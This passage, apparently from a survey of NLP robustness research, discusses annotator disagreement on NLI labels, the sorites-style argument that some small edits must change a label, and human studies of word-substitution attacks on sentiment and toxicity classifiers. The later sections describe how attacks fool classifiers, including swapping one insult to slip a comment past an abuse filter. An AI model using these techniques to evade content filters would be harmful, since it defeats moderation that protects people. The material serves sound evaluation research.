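These divisions also occur in text that nobody has attacked. For their main study, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. The raters moved a slider from definitely false to definitely true to show how likely the hypothesis was. Removing unreliable raters and unusable answers left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

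If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one curve to each pair, then a mixture that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the mixture gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight, which suggests a second group of readers with a different answer. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

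The sample was balanced across labels, so the 20% figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary text. The method also detects separate groups more easily than vagueness. If ratings of a vague pair spread evenly around the middle, a single wide curve fits them well and the pair looks like consensus. In the context experiment, the mixture's advantage grew between words and sentences but hardly changed when raters saw a paragraph. The extra spread at paragraph level may therefore come more from tired readers than from new interpretations.

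Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They published these, together with labels for another task, as ChaosNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so people disagree about these pairs more often than about NLI pairs in general.

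To keep careless workers out, they set an entry test, which about 40% of applicants failed. About one in ten of the items after that was a check with a known answer, and they blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these checks right.

The larger panels overturned the original majority label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman wearing headphones and the hypothesis says she is listening to music. The first five annotators had voted 3–2 for entailment, but the new panel corrected the label to neutral by 93–7. For another pair, annotators judged whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The vote went from 3–2 to 50–50, so adding annotators only confirmed that readers are divided.

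The splits were also repeatable. Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 labels on a sample of pairs. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of answers was about 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. By comparison, an even three-way split was 0.38 away from the human answers for SNLI and 0.30 for MNLI.

Small panels can miss divisions among readers. If readers are evenly split between two labels, three randomly chosen annotators will still agree unanimously a quarter of the time ($2 \times 0.5^3$), and five will about 6% of the time. A unanimous vote from three people is therefore weak evidence that a text is clear.

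### Legitimate variation or careless work

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, excluding errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the competing answers can't all be right. On this view, a majority vote makes sense for deciding whether an image contains a bird, but often not for deciding whether a comment is toxic. Researchers who reduce answers to the second kind of question to one label train and test models as if the annotators had been certain. Plank therefore urged researchers to publish every annotator's answer.

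The opposing view treats disagreement mainly as a fault in the data, to be removed by voting or by dropping the disputed items. Some evidence supports this. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) examines sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader must supply an activity such as reading. Annotators disagreed about what followed from these sentences, although typically only one label was correct. The study attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, in which case keeping all the answers would preserve mistakes.

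Loose guidelines are partly a deliberate choice. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 for a more precise definition of the NLI task. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and later large datasets mostly followed his approach. Stricter rules would probably have produced fewer split votes, but the labels would be weaker evidence of how people ordinarily read.

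A vote can also be repeatable because annotators share a habit. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, the premise says that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so strictly the hypothesis doesn't follow, but 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. Either nearly all of them were careless or the strict standard is wrong for everyday inference, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

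In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation by having annotators check their own work. Four annotators, most of them computational linguistics students, labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They could give a pair several labels but had to write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

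Before the check, the annotators had given each of the 500 pairs an average of 1.76 different labels, for a total of 878. The check removed 129 of these and lowered the average to 1.50. When most of the other annotators had to accept a label's reason instead, the average fell to 1.28. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 pairs (37.6%). This presumably includes pairs where someone withdrew a reason but the label remained, because the 129 removed labels can come from at most 129 pairs.

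Whether a label counts as an error can depend on how error is defined. In one example, the premise says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as \$5. One annotator chose entailment, but all four annotators later rejected the reason given for it. Another chose contradiction and later withdrew it, although two colleagues found the reason sensible. The contradiction label was therefore an error by the annotator's own check but legitimate by the colleagues' judgement.

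Rechecking annotators' reasons for their labels also found more errors than counting votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how likely they seemed to be errors and examined the top 100. That set contained 47 errors when they ranked by how many fellow annotators accepted the reasons, 35 when they ranked by the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers, and about 15 when they ranked at random.

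About 85% of the labels passed the self-check, which supports Plank's position, at least for pairs chosen because people had already disagreed about them. The sample is small, though, and reading colleagues' reasons may have changed some annotators' minds. The result also supports part of the opposing view, since a split vote alone does not show that both answers are legitimate.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to the VariErr data to separate difficult items from lasting differences between annotators. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in NLI directly. *Position* (2026) goes further than Plank and argues that every ground truth is a human construction.

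### From clear to borderline

A small edit can turn a clear text into a borderline one without giving it the opposite label. Replacing "good" with "adequate" makes a review vague. Adding a sentence of criticism can make a positive review mixed, and typos can make a text meaningless.

Suppose an attack changes "The acting is good" to "The acting is adequate". Ten out of ten readers call the original positive, but only six call the edited version positive, and the other four call it negative. The majority label is still positive, so if a model switches to "negative", its answer counts as an error even though four readers agree with it. It would count the same way if all ten readers had called the edited version positive.

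The height model gives the same pattern. If a man's height changes from 190 cm to 182 cm, the share of readers who call him tall falls from 98% to 66%. That is still a majority, but further small reductions would eventually reverse it.

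## Why some small edits must change the label

As small edits make a review less enthusiastic, fewer readers call it positive, and no single edit needs to look important. But if every version has exactly one correct label, and the first and last versions have different labels, at least one edit must change the label. The same is true for any task in which a series of small edits can turn a text with one label into a text with another.

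### The chain argument

1. Some texts are positive and some are negative.
2. A finite chain of permitted edits leads from a positive text to a negative one.
3. Every text in the chain has exactly one label.
4. Therefore, at least one edit in the chain changes the label.

The chain starts with a positive text and ends with a negative one, so it must contain a first text that is not positive. The text just before that one is positive, so the edit between the two changed the label.

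Suppose someone repeatedly replaces the adjective in the review "The acting is excellent" with a similar but slightly less positive one, and a hundred readers label each version. The numbers are invented.

| "The acting is ..." | Readers choosing "positive" | Majority label | Label with a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 95 | positive | positive |
| great | 94 | positive | positive |
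| good | 92 | positive | positive |
| solid | 88 | positive | positive |
| decent | 80 | positive | positive |
| tolerable | 60 | positive | none |
| so-so | 41 | negative | none |
| mediocre | 22 | negative | negative |
| weak | 8 | negative | negative |
| poor | 5 | negative | negative |

If the majority label is correct, editing "tolerable" to "so-so" changes the correct label. A perfect model would change its answer too, but a tester who had copied the original label, "positive", would count that as an error. A model that never changed its answer after any of these edits would have to give "excellent" and "poor" the same label.

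The argument guarantees one such edit per chain but doesn't show how common these edits are. An attack that starts from "excellent" and makes one swap won't reach that edit. An attack can shift the tone further in a longer review, because it can make several swaps that each make the review slightly less positive.

The argument also holds when labels aren't vague. In a word problem about apples, changing "gives away 5" to "gives away 6" changes the answer, and everyone can see which edit changed it. With a vague label like "positive", it's much harder to say which edit changes the label.

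### Synonyms, unlabelled texts and graded labels

Premise 2 is false for exact synonyms, because if no edit changes the meaning, the last text means the same as the first, however long the chain is. But attack programs choose words that are only similar, and small differences can add up. For example, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) required the word vectors of two "synonyms" to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows an angle of up to about 37° between them. Two such steps can reach 74°, where the similarity is only 0.28, and five can reach a vector that points the opposite way. Whether a real chain goes that far depends on the words available.

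Typos can form chains too. "A tight plot" becomes "a light plot" and then "a slight plot" by changing one letter and adding another.

Premise 3 looks doubtful for "tolerable" and "so-so". A tester could leave such texts unlabelled, as the 70% threshold does in the table. Then no edit turns a positive text directly into a negative one, but the edit from "decent" to "tolerable" removes the label, and the edit from "so-so" to "mediocre" assigns a new one. A tester who copies the label from "decent" to "tolerable" wrongly records "positive" for a text that has no label. Adding an "almost positive" category would only create another boundary. However many categories there are, some edit must cross from one to another if the two ends of the chain belong to different categories.

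A better reply is that labels come in degrees. In the table, support for "positive" falls from 95% to 5% in nine edits. That is 90 points, or 10 per edit on average, so at least one edit must lower support by 10 points or more. In general, if support falls from $p_0$ to $p_n$ in $n$ edits, some edit lowers it by at least

$$\frac{p_0 - p_n}{n}.$$

With ninety edits, each could lower support by a single point, so the reply is right that no edit has to matter much. But that doesn't justify a test that gives each text one label and counts every mismatch as a full error. Such a test can also miss larger shifts, including the biggest drop in the table, 20 points between "decent" and "tolerable", because the majority label stays the same.

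### The sorites paradox

The chain argument is related to the sorites paradox, which scholars usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) gives three conditions for such an argument. The cases must form a finite series along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The ten reviews roughly meet these conditions.

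The heap argument relies on the premise that one grain never makes a difference, a property philosophers call tolerance. Label preservation likewise assumes that one small edit never changes the label. A tester who accepted this without exception could copy the label "positive" through nine edits and end up with "The acting is poor" as a positive review. The chain argument instead starts from the fact that "poor" is negative and concludes that tolerance fails somewhere in the chain. Philosophers call this form of argument the line-drawing version of the sorites.

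Most philosophers who have worked on the paradox reject the tolerance premise, but they disagree about why it fails. Epistemicists believe that a vague word has a sharp boundary whose location nobody can know. In their view, one edit in the chain changes the label, and no panel of annotators could find out which. Even epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe.

Supervaluationists believe that borderline cases are neither true nor false, so they reject premise 3. They consider every acceptable way of making a word precise and count a statement as true only if it is true on all of them. "Some edit in this chain changes the label" is true, because every precise version of "positive" has a cut-off somewhere. "The edit from 'tolerable' to 'so-so' changes the label" is not true, because other precise versions put the cut-off elsewhere. Both camps therefore accept the conclusion of the chain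 argument.

Under epistemicism's margin-for-error principle, if someone knows that a vague word applies to one case, it also applies to cases that differ only slightly. Otherwise the person would have been right by luck. A single slight edit to a review that readers know to be positive would therefore leave it positive, and such edits would change labels only among borderline texts. But the principle covers only one edit, and attacks often make several. The edit must also be slight in how much praise it removes, so inserting "not" doesn't qualify.

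People who judge such a series also have to switch category at some point. *Notes to Sorites Paradox* (Raffman and Hyde, 2025) describes how people judge neighbouring ages in pairs. They call someone who is exactly 65 "old" when comparing them with someone a day older, but "middle-aged" when comparing them with someone a day younger. If people judge reviews in the same way, showing them the original and edited texts side by side is a weak check, because they could say that the label was unchanged for every edit in the table.

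### Constant in the ball and exact in the ball

Learning theory has a formal version of the chain argument. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two definitions of robustness. Let $h$ be the model, $c$ the correct labelling and $D$ the distribution of test inputs. The "ball" $B_\rho(x)$ contains every input that is at most $\rho$ changes away from $x$. The two risks are

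$$R^C_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(x)\big],$$

$$R^E_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(z)\big].$$

The constant-in-the-ball risk, $R^C$, uses the original input's label, as the corrupted-instance definition does. The exact-in-the-ball risk, $R^E$, uses the edited input's label, as the error-region definition does.

For the constant-in-the-ball risk $R^C$ to be zero, the model must give the original label everywhere in the ball around each test input. If the balls around two test inputs overlap, the model can give only one answer in the overlap, so both inputs must have the same label. If all the balls join into one connected region, every test input must have the same label. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that $R^C$ can then be zero only if the correct labelling is constant.

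To see how this affects scores, suppose the ten reviews are equally likely test inputs, each review's majority label is correct, and an attacker can replace a review with the one directly above or below it in the table.

| Model | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all ten reviews | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong only on "tolerable" | 20% | 30% |
| Always answers "positive" | 40% | 50% |

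The constant-in-the-ball definition gives the perfect model a risk of 20%, because the attacker can cross the boundary from "tolerable" or from "so-so". It gives the same risk to the model that is wrong about "tolerable", while the exact definition gives the two models different risks. A perfect model can even have a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% if the label depends on whether a sum of bits is odd or even, since flipping any one of those bits changes the label.

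Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, even though it requires labels for the edited inputs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also uses it.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) proves that a classifier's prediction stays constant throughout the ball around an input, except for some inputs and some decision thresholds. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because a classifier that gave constant predictions around every possible input would give the same answer everywhere.

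### Too sensitive or too invariant

A model can change its answer when the label stays the same, or keep its answer when the label changes. Tramèr and colleagues call an input that causes the first failure a sensitivity-based adversarial example, and one that causes the second an invariance-based adversarial example. Given an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly, an invariance-based example $x^*$ satisfies

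$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot, \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Under the $\bot$ condition, an edit that only makes a text impossible to label doesn't count. The distance limit excludes trivial cases. Without it, any "8" that a model misclassifies as a "3" would be an invariance-based example for every "3" in the dataset. In the earlier NLI case, a model that still predicts "entailment" after "kid" becomes "girl" is too invariant.

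Protecting a model against one failure can cause the other. Rounding every pixel to black or white can make a digit classifier robust, because it removes most small changes. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that images people read as a "1" and a "4" can become identical after rounding. A classifier that receives only the rounded image has to give both the same answer.

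Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to how researchers measure distance between inputs. They call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Most simple measures are misaligned. For example, if distance is the number of changed words, "The acting is good" is close to "The acting isn't good", which has a different label, and far from "Every performance convinced me", which has the same label.

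Because of misalignment, no limit $\varepsilon$ prevents both failures. A limit low enough to exclude "The acting isn't good" also excludes "Every performance convinced me", so a model can pass the test and still misread the second sentence. Raising the limit to include the second sentence also lets in the negated one, which a model must then label positive to pass.

A perfectly aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof has two directions:

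- **From distance to classifier.** Take one correctly labelled example from each class. Give any new input the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the example from the input's own class is the nearest, so the label is always correct.
- **From classifier to distance.** If a perfect classifier exists, set the distance between two inputs to 0 when it gives them the same label and to 1 when it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

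The lemma implies that no similarity threshold in a text attack can separate all label-preserving edits from all label-changing ones unless the similarity measure already contains the solution to the task. But a tester may not need complete separation. The lemma doesn't rule out a filter that accepts only edits that preserve the label, even if it also rejects many that do, and such a filter can still be useful.

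### The handwritten-digit experiment

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the conflict on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their program took an image of one digit and looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the first image to look more like the second. In one version, every pixel could change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version kept the number of changed pixels low, and its successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor.

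Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. The automated attack changed the label of 55% of the images when it altered only a few pixels, and 37% when it could alter every pixel by up to 0.4. Hand-made alterations with the same 0.4 limit changed the label 88% of the time.

They then tested a model with a certificate, a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at or above 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only about 60% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction, 63% in its results). On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

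The proof is correct. It guarantees constant-in-the-ball robustness, so the model will keep the original label even on an image that people now read as a different digit.

Other robust models had the same problem. On the automatically altered images that people relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an ordinary model agreed with people's labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, which had 60% accuracy under conventional attacks of that size, agreed only 8% of the time. Training against larger changes made models more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, and even training against changes below 0.1 left them more vulnerable than an ordinary model.

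Standard accuracy doesn't reveal this because the dataset contains few in-between images. Cleaning and centring the digits also makes some irrelevant features predictive. The number of bright pixels, for instance, isn't what makes a digit an "8", but it predicts an "8" fairly well in MNIST and survives large perturbations.

Training on both kinds of adversarial example can reduce the conflict. When Rauter and colleagues trained a network against sensitivity-based examples, its accuracy on the hand-made invariance-based ones fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training it on both kinds together, with human labels for the invariance-based images, gave 79.0% accuracy on sensitivity-based examples and 71.0% on invariance-based ones.

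### What carries over to text

The definitions and the lemma apply to text because they work with any distance measure, but the percentages don't because they depend on the dataset and on a limit of 0.4, which is a large change to a pixel.

Text is harder than images in one respect, because it has no equivalent of a pixel change too small to affect the label. The human evidence is also likely to be less clear for text, because people already disagree about some unedited sentences, whereas they agree almost perfectly on ordinary digits, so a changed digit stands out.

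Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in language models. They call sensitivity-based examples "fickle" and invariance-based ones "obstinate". They created fickle examples by replacing words with synonyms, and obstinate ones by replacing a single word with an antonym. An antonym attack succeeds if the model's answer doesn't change.

Training BERT on MNLI with SAFER, which randomly swaps synonyms, lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

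The trade-off is less general than these results suggest. Another training method, A2T, also reduced synonym attacks but barely affected antonym attacks on MNLI. On a dataset of paired questions, it lowered BERT's antonym rate from 45% to 36%. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found no significant trade-off on MNLI.

The antonym rates also depend on the assumption that an antonym changes the label. Chen and colleagues reported no human check of this assumption, and they acknowledge that it can fail. In "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the sentence entails "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its answer is right, but the test counts it as fooled. The antonym rates may therefore be too high, just as synonym attack rates are too high when a synonym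 changes the label.

The paper's training method, Balanced Adversarial Training, teaches the model to represent a text as similar to its synonym version and different from its antonym version. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's antonym rate to 34% and its synonym rate to 26%, though SAFER did better on synonyms alone.

### Edits that change the label on purpose

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to change each example's correct label by editing its text as little as possible. An NLI model trained on 500,000 original sentence pairs was right on 90.4% of unedited pairs. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and to 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise.

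A model trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 44.6% on revised premises. Replacing many of those pairs with the same number of revised ones raised the score to 64.6% but lowered accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same idea for testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of a test item, usually with a different label from the original. Experts on ten datasets wrote the edits and supplied the new labels without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

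On IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. Some of the researchers labelled a sample of at least 100 reviews that colleagues had edited. Their accuracy was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. The edited reviews were therefore not much harder for people, which makes BERT's drop easier to attribute to the model.

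A contrast set can reveal a model's faults, but even a good score doesn't prove that the model is right about every nearby text, because nobody can label them all. Gardner and colleagues also considered generating the edits automatically, but concluded that a program would usually need to be able to do the task already to reliably change a text's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues proved something similar about distance measures.

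The experts' edits also tend to skip borderline cases. In one IMDB review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" became "creates a deep connection with the audience". The new label is obvious because the editor meant to change it. A synonym attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, even if the last word it inserted, such as "tolerable", leaves the review's sentiment unclear.

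## Studies that asked people to label perturbed texts

When an attack stops after substituting a word like "tolerable", the review's label may be unchanged, different or borderline. The program can't detect which, so between 2018 and 2023 several groups of researchers asked people to label the edited texts. The share that kept their original label ranged from 31% to 93%, depending on the attack and the task, as well as on what the researchers asked and how they counted the answers.

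### Checks by the developers of attacks

Attack developers were the first to ask people to check perturbed texts, and they generally reported favourable results. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that rewrites whole sentences as well as single words. In one example, a long, affectionate review of a dog groomer, the attack replaced "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" with "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below", and the classifier went from 100% positive to 100% negative. The rest of the review still praises the groomer, so a careful reader would be unlikely to relabel it. Lei and colleagues report that a human evaluation supported the quality and coherence of their edited texts.

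Such checks were usually small. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists the human evaluations in fifteen attack papers. Three papers had no human evaluation, and two didn't report how many people took part. Eight relied on between two and six people, including the two who judged TextFooler's output. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 participants. The largest group, 297 people, evaluated TextBugger, which combines typos with word changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider the conclusions of the earlier, smaller studies too optimistic.

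The studies were small. Each team also mainly tested its own attack and chose its own questions, so the results don't show which attacks preserve labels better. And two judges are too few to show how divided readers are.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Independent comparisons were less favourable. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the output of several attacks on sentiment classifiers. They concluded that most of the attacks fooled the classifiers, but the edited text was often unnatural and the original label was "not properly preserved".

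Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the study with the most participants, 378. They used nine word-substitution attacks on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and on Yelp reviews of businesses, with no text longer than 50 words. They recruited 200 participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest through advertisements on social media and university networks.

Each participant first read five edited and five unedited texts in random order, one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same text. The instruction was "Label the text as positive or negative sentiment", with no third option. Participants also judged each text's grammar and clarity and whether a computer had altered it. Later in the survey, they compared edited texts with the originals and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

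Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the unedited ones. About 28% of the answers on edited texts therefore disagreed with the dataset, but so did about 11% of the answers on texts that nobody had edited. The edits can account for only part of the 28%. The results also varied greatly between attacks:

| Attack | Answers matching the dataset label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
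|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

The label results for the first four attacks didn't differ significantly from those for unedited texts. FGA is a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

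The two attacks at the bottom, BAE and CLARE, choose replacements with a masked language model, as does BERT-Attack. The model predicts a missing word from the words around it, so a replacement can fit the sentence but change its meaning. For example, "wonderful" fits "The acting is ___" as well as "terrible" does. TextFooler instead starts from a list of near-synonyms.

Readers could produce a match rate of 55.4%, which is close to chance, with or without guessing. If an attack clearly reversed the sentiment of half the reviews and left the sentiment of the other half unchanged and clear, attentive readers would match the dataset label 50% of the time without guessing. If every edited review were unreadable, the rate would also be about 50%. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so they couldn't show which of these had happened.

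Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the original label. They tested edits spread evenly over different sizes, up to 40% of the words in a text, or 20% for FGA and IGA. Changing more words did make texts less clear and more suspicious. This makes sense for sentiment labels, because one word can reverse the meaning of a short review, while a dozen harmless replacements only make it awkward. Capping the number of changed words therefore does little to keep the label from changing.

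The participants' level of English didn't affect the labelling results either. They did notice the edits, judging 60.33% of the edited texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. This matters to a spammer who wants to go unnoticed, but a reader who can tell that a program altered a film review can still recognize that the review is negative.

### Film reviews and abusive comments

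*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collects 1.5 million successful attacks, mainly so that researchers can train programs to recognise which attack produced a text. It includes every edit that changed a model's answer, whether or not the original label still fit the text. Adversarial GLUE, a smaller benchmark, contains only attacks that people have verified.

One original text in TCAB is "the acting is amateurish". Two attacks misspelled the last word as "amateirish" and "aateurish", and a third, IGA, replaced it with "enthusiastic". The classifier labeled all three edited texts "positive", and all three edits count as successful attacks, although "positive" is the correct label for the third. IGA had the highest match rate of the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, so a high rate doesn't rule out individual edits that reverse the meaning.

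To estimate how often edited texts kept their original labels, Asthana and colleagues drew a random sample from every combination of attack, model and dataset. Five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each of 5,581 edited texts from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "strongly positive" for sentiment or "strongly toxic" for abuse. The researchers counted a label as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. They counted a median of exactly 3 as not preserved, except for tweets originally labeled "neutral".

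By this rule, 67.6% of the labels survived, with a large difference between the two tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Labels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about climate change | sentiment | 48.3% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | sentiment | 50.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | sentiment | 52.4% |
| Hatebase tweets | abuse | 80.7% |
| Wikipedia comments | abuse | 81.2% |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | abuse | 81.3% |

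Abusive comments often contain several insults, so changing one of them seldom makes the comment polite. In one Wikipedia comment, TextFooler replaced "moron" with "cretin" and the classifier changed its label to "non-toxic", although the comment still called its target a fool with little or no brain. The choice of texts may also have raised the abuse figures. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments, because people who want to evade a filter have no reason to disguise harmless ones. A worker who tends to call any rude text toxic would therefore raise the score. In sentiment analysis, the sample contains both positive and negative texts, so a similar habit would raise the score on some texts and lower it on others.

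The sentiment figures don't mean that half the attacks reversed the sentiment. Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unedited texts, so nobody can tell how many of these labels the workers would have missed anyway. The typo attacks give a rough indication. DeepWordBug only changes letters, and readers can usually still recognise a misspelt "amateurish", yet only 58% of its SST-2 edits and 48% of its climate edits kept their label by this measure. Misspellings are unlikely to have reversed the sentiment of so many texts. More plausibly, many workers chose the middle of the scale, struggled with the text or disagreed with the dataset from the start.

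### People as attackers

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked whether people could find better edits than programs. They gave 43 crowdworkers film reviews from IMDB and told them to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words while preserving the meaning and keeping the grammar correct. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed how each change affected its answer.

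Crowdworkers who had to follow rules about meaning and grammar fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice round without those rules, they had fooled it 86% of the time. Researchers with NLP experience fooled it less often than the crowdworkers did under the full rules.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews and had 120 other people rate the sentiment of the results from 1 to 5. Each text received about 3.5 ratings on average. A mean above 3 counted as positive and a mean below 3 as negative. This gave the following rates of preserved sentiment:

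| Who or what made the edits | Edits that fooled the classifier | Edits that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO | 82% | no such edits |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 100% (one text) |

The workers were told to preserve the meaning, yet independent readers found that 42% of their successful edits had changed the sentiment. People who are trying to fool a classifier are evidently poor judges of their own edits. They can see when the classifier's output changes, but nobody tells them when the correct label has changed too. TextFooler does have one check, since it compares every candidate word with the original.

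The difference between the two columns matters for every attack. A good classifier changes its prediction when the sentiment changes, so edits that reverse a review's sentiment are more likely than others to count as "successes". Checking a random sample of all edits would therefore find fewer changed labels than checking only the successful ones, which are the only edits that attack success rates count.

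Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose mean rating was exactly 3. This makes a two-way comparison easier, but it excludes some of the most borderline texts. Counting them as lost labels, as Asthana and colleagues did with a median of 3, would have lowered the affected rates.

### Texts that stop making sense

Most of these designs can't distinguish a text with a clear new label from one with no clear label. Moradi and Samwald (2021) made this distinction in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. Their edits were random and meant to imitate everyday errors, not chosen to fool a model. The texts came from five tasks: classifying questions by type, rating sentiment, finding names, comparing sentences and answering questions.

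Twenty participants saw each edited text next to the original. In the first part, each judged 30 texts with milder edits, such as typos, repeated words and changes of verb tense. They said whether each text was understandable and still had the same meaning. On average, they said yes for 94% of the texts.

The second part covered riskier edits, with 20 texts per participant. The program had deleted a word, changed the word order, substituted synonyms, or inserted or removed a negation. For example, "How much was a ticket for the Titanic?" became "How much a ticket for the Titanic?", and "What precious stone is a form of pure carbon?" became "What valued rock is a form of pure carbon?" Participants judged whether the result was still meaningful and still fitted the dataset's label:

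- 39% were meaningful and fitted the label.
- 12% were meaningful but needed a different label.
- 49% no longer made sense.

Meaningless texts were therefore four times as common as texts whose label had clearly changed. This ratio can't be applied to attacks like TextFooler, because it averages over four kinds of edit, which leaves the effect of synonyms alone unknown, and because inserting a "not" is often meant to change the label. The result does show that a forced choice can hide many meaningless texts. If readers had to choose between two labels and guessed whenever a text made no sense, they would choose the original label for about half of the meaningless texts. The match rate would then be $39 + 49/2 = 63.5\%$, and nearly two thirds of the texts would seem to have kept their labels.

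### A changed meaning and a changed label

Some studies ask whether an edit changed the meaning of a text, and others ask whether it changed the label. The answers can be very different. Let $m(x)$ be the meaning of a text $x$, and let $g$ be the rule that assigns a label to a meaning. Then

$$m(x') = m(x) \;\Rightarrow\; g(m(x')) = g(m(x)).$$

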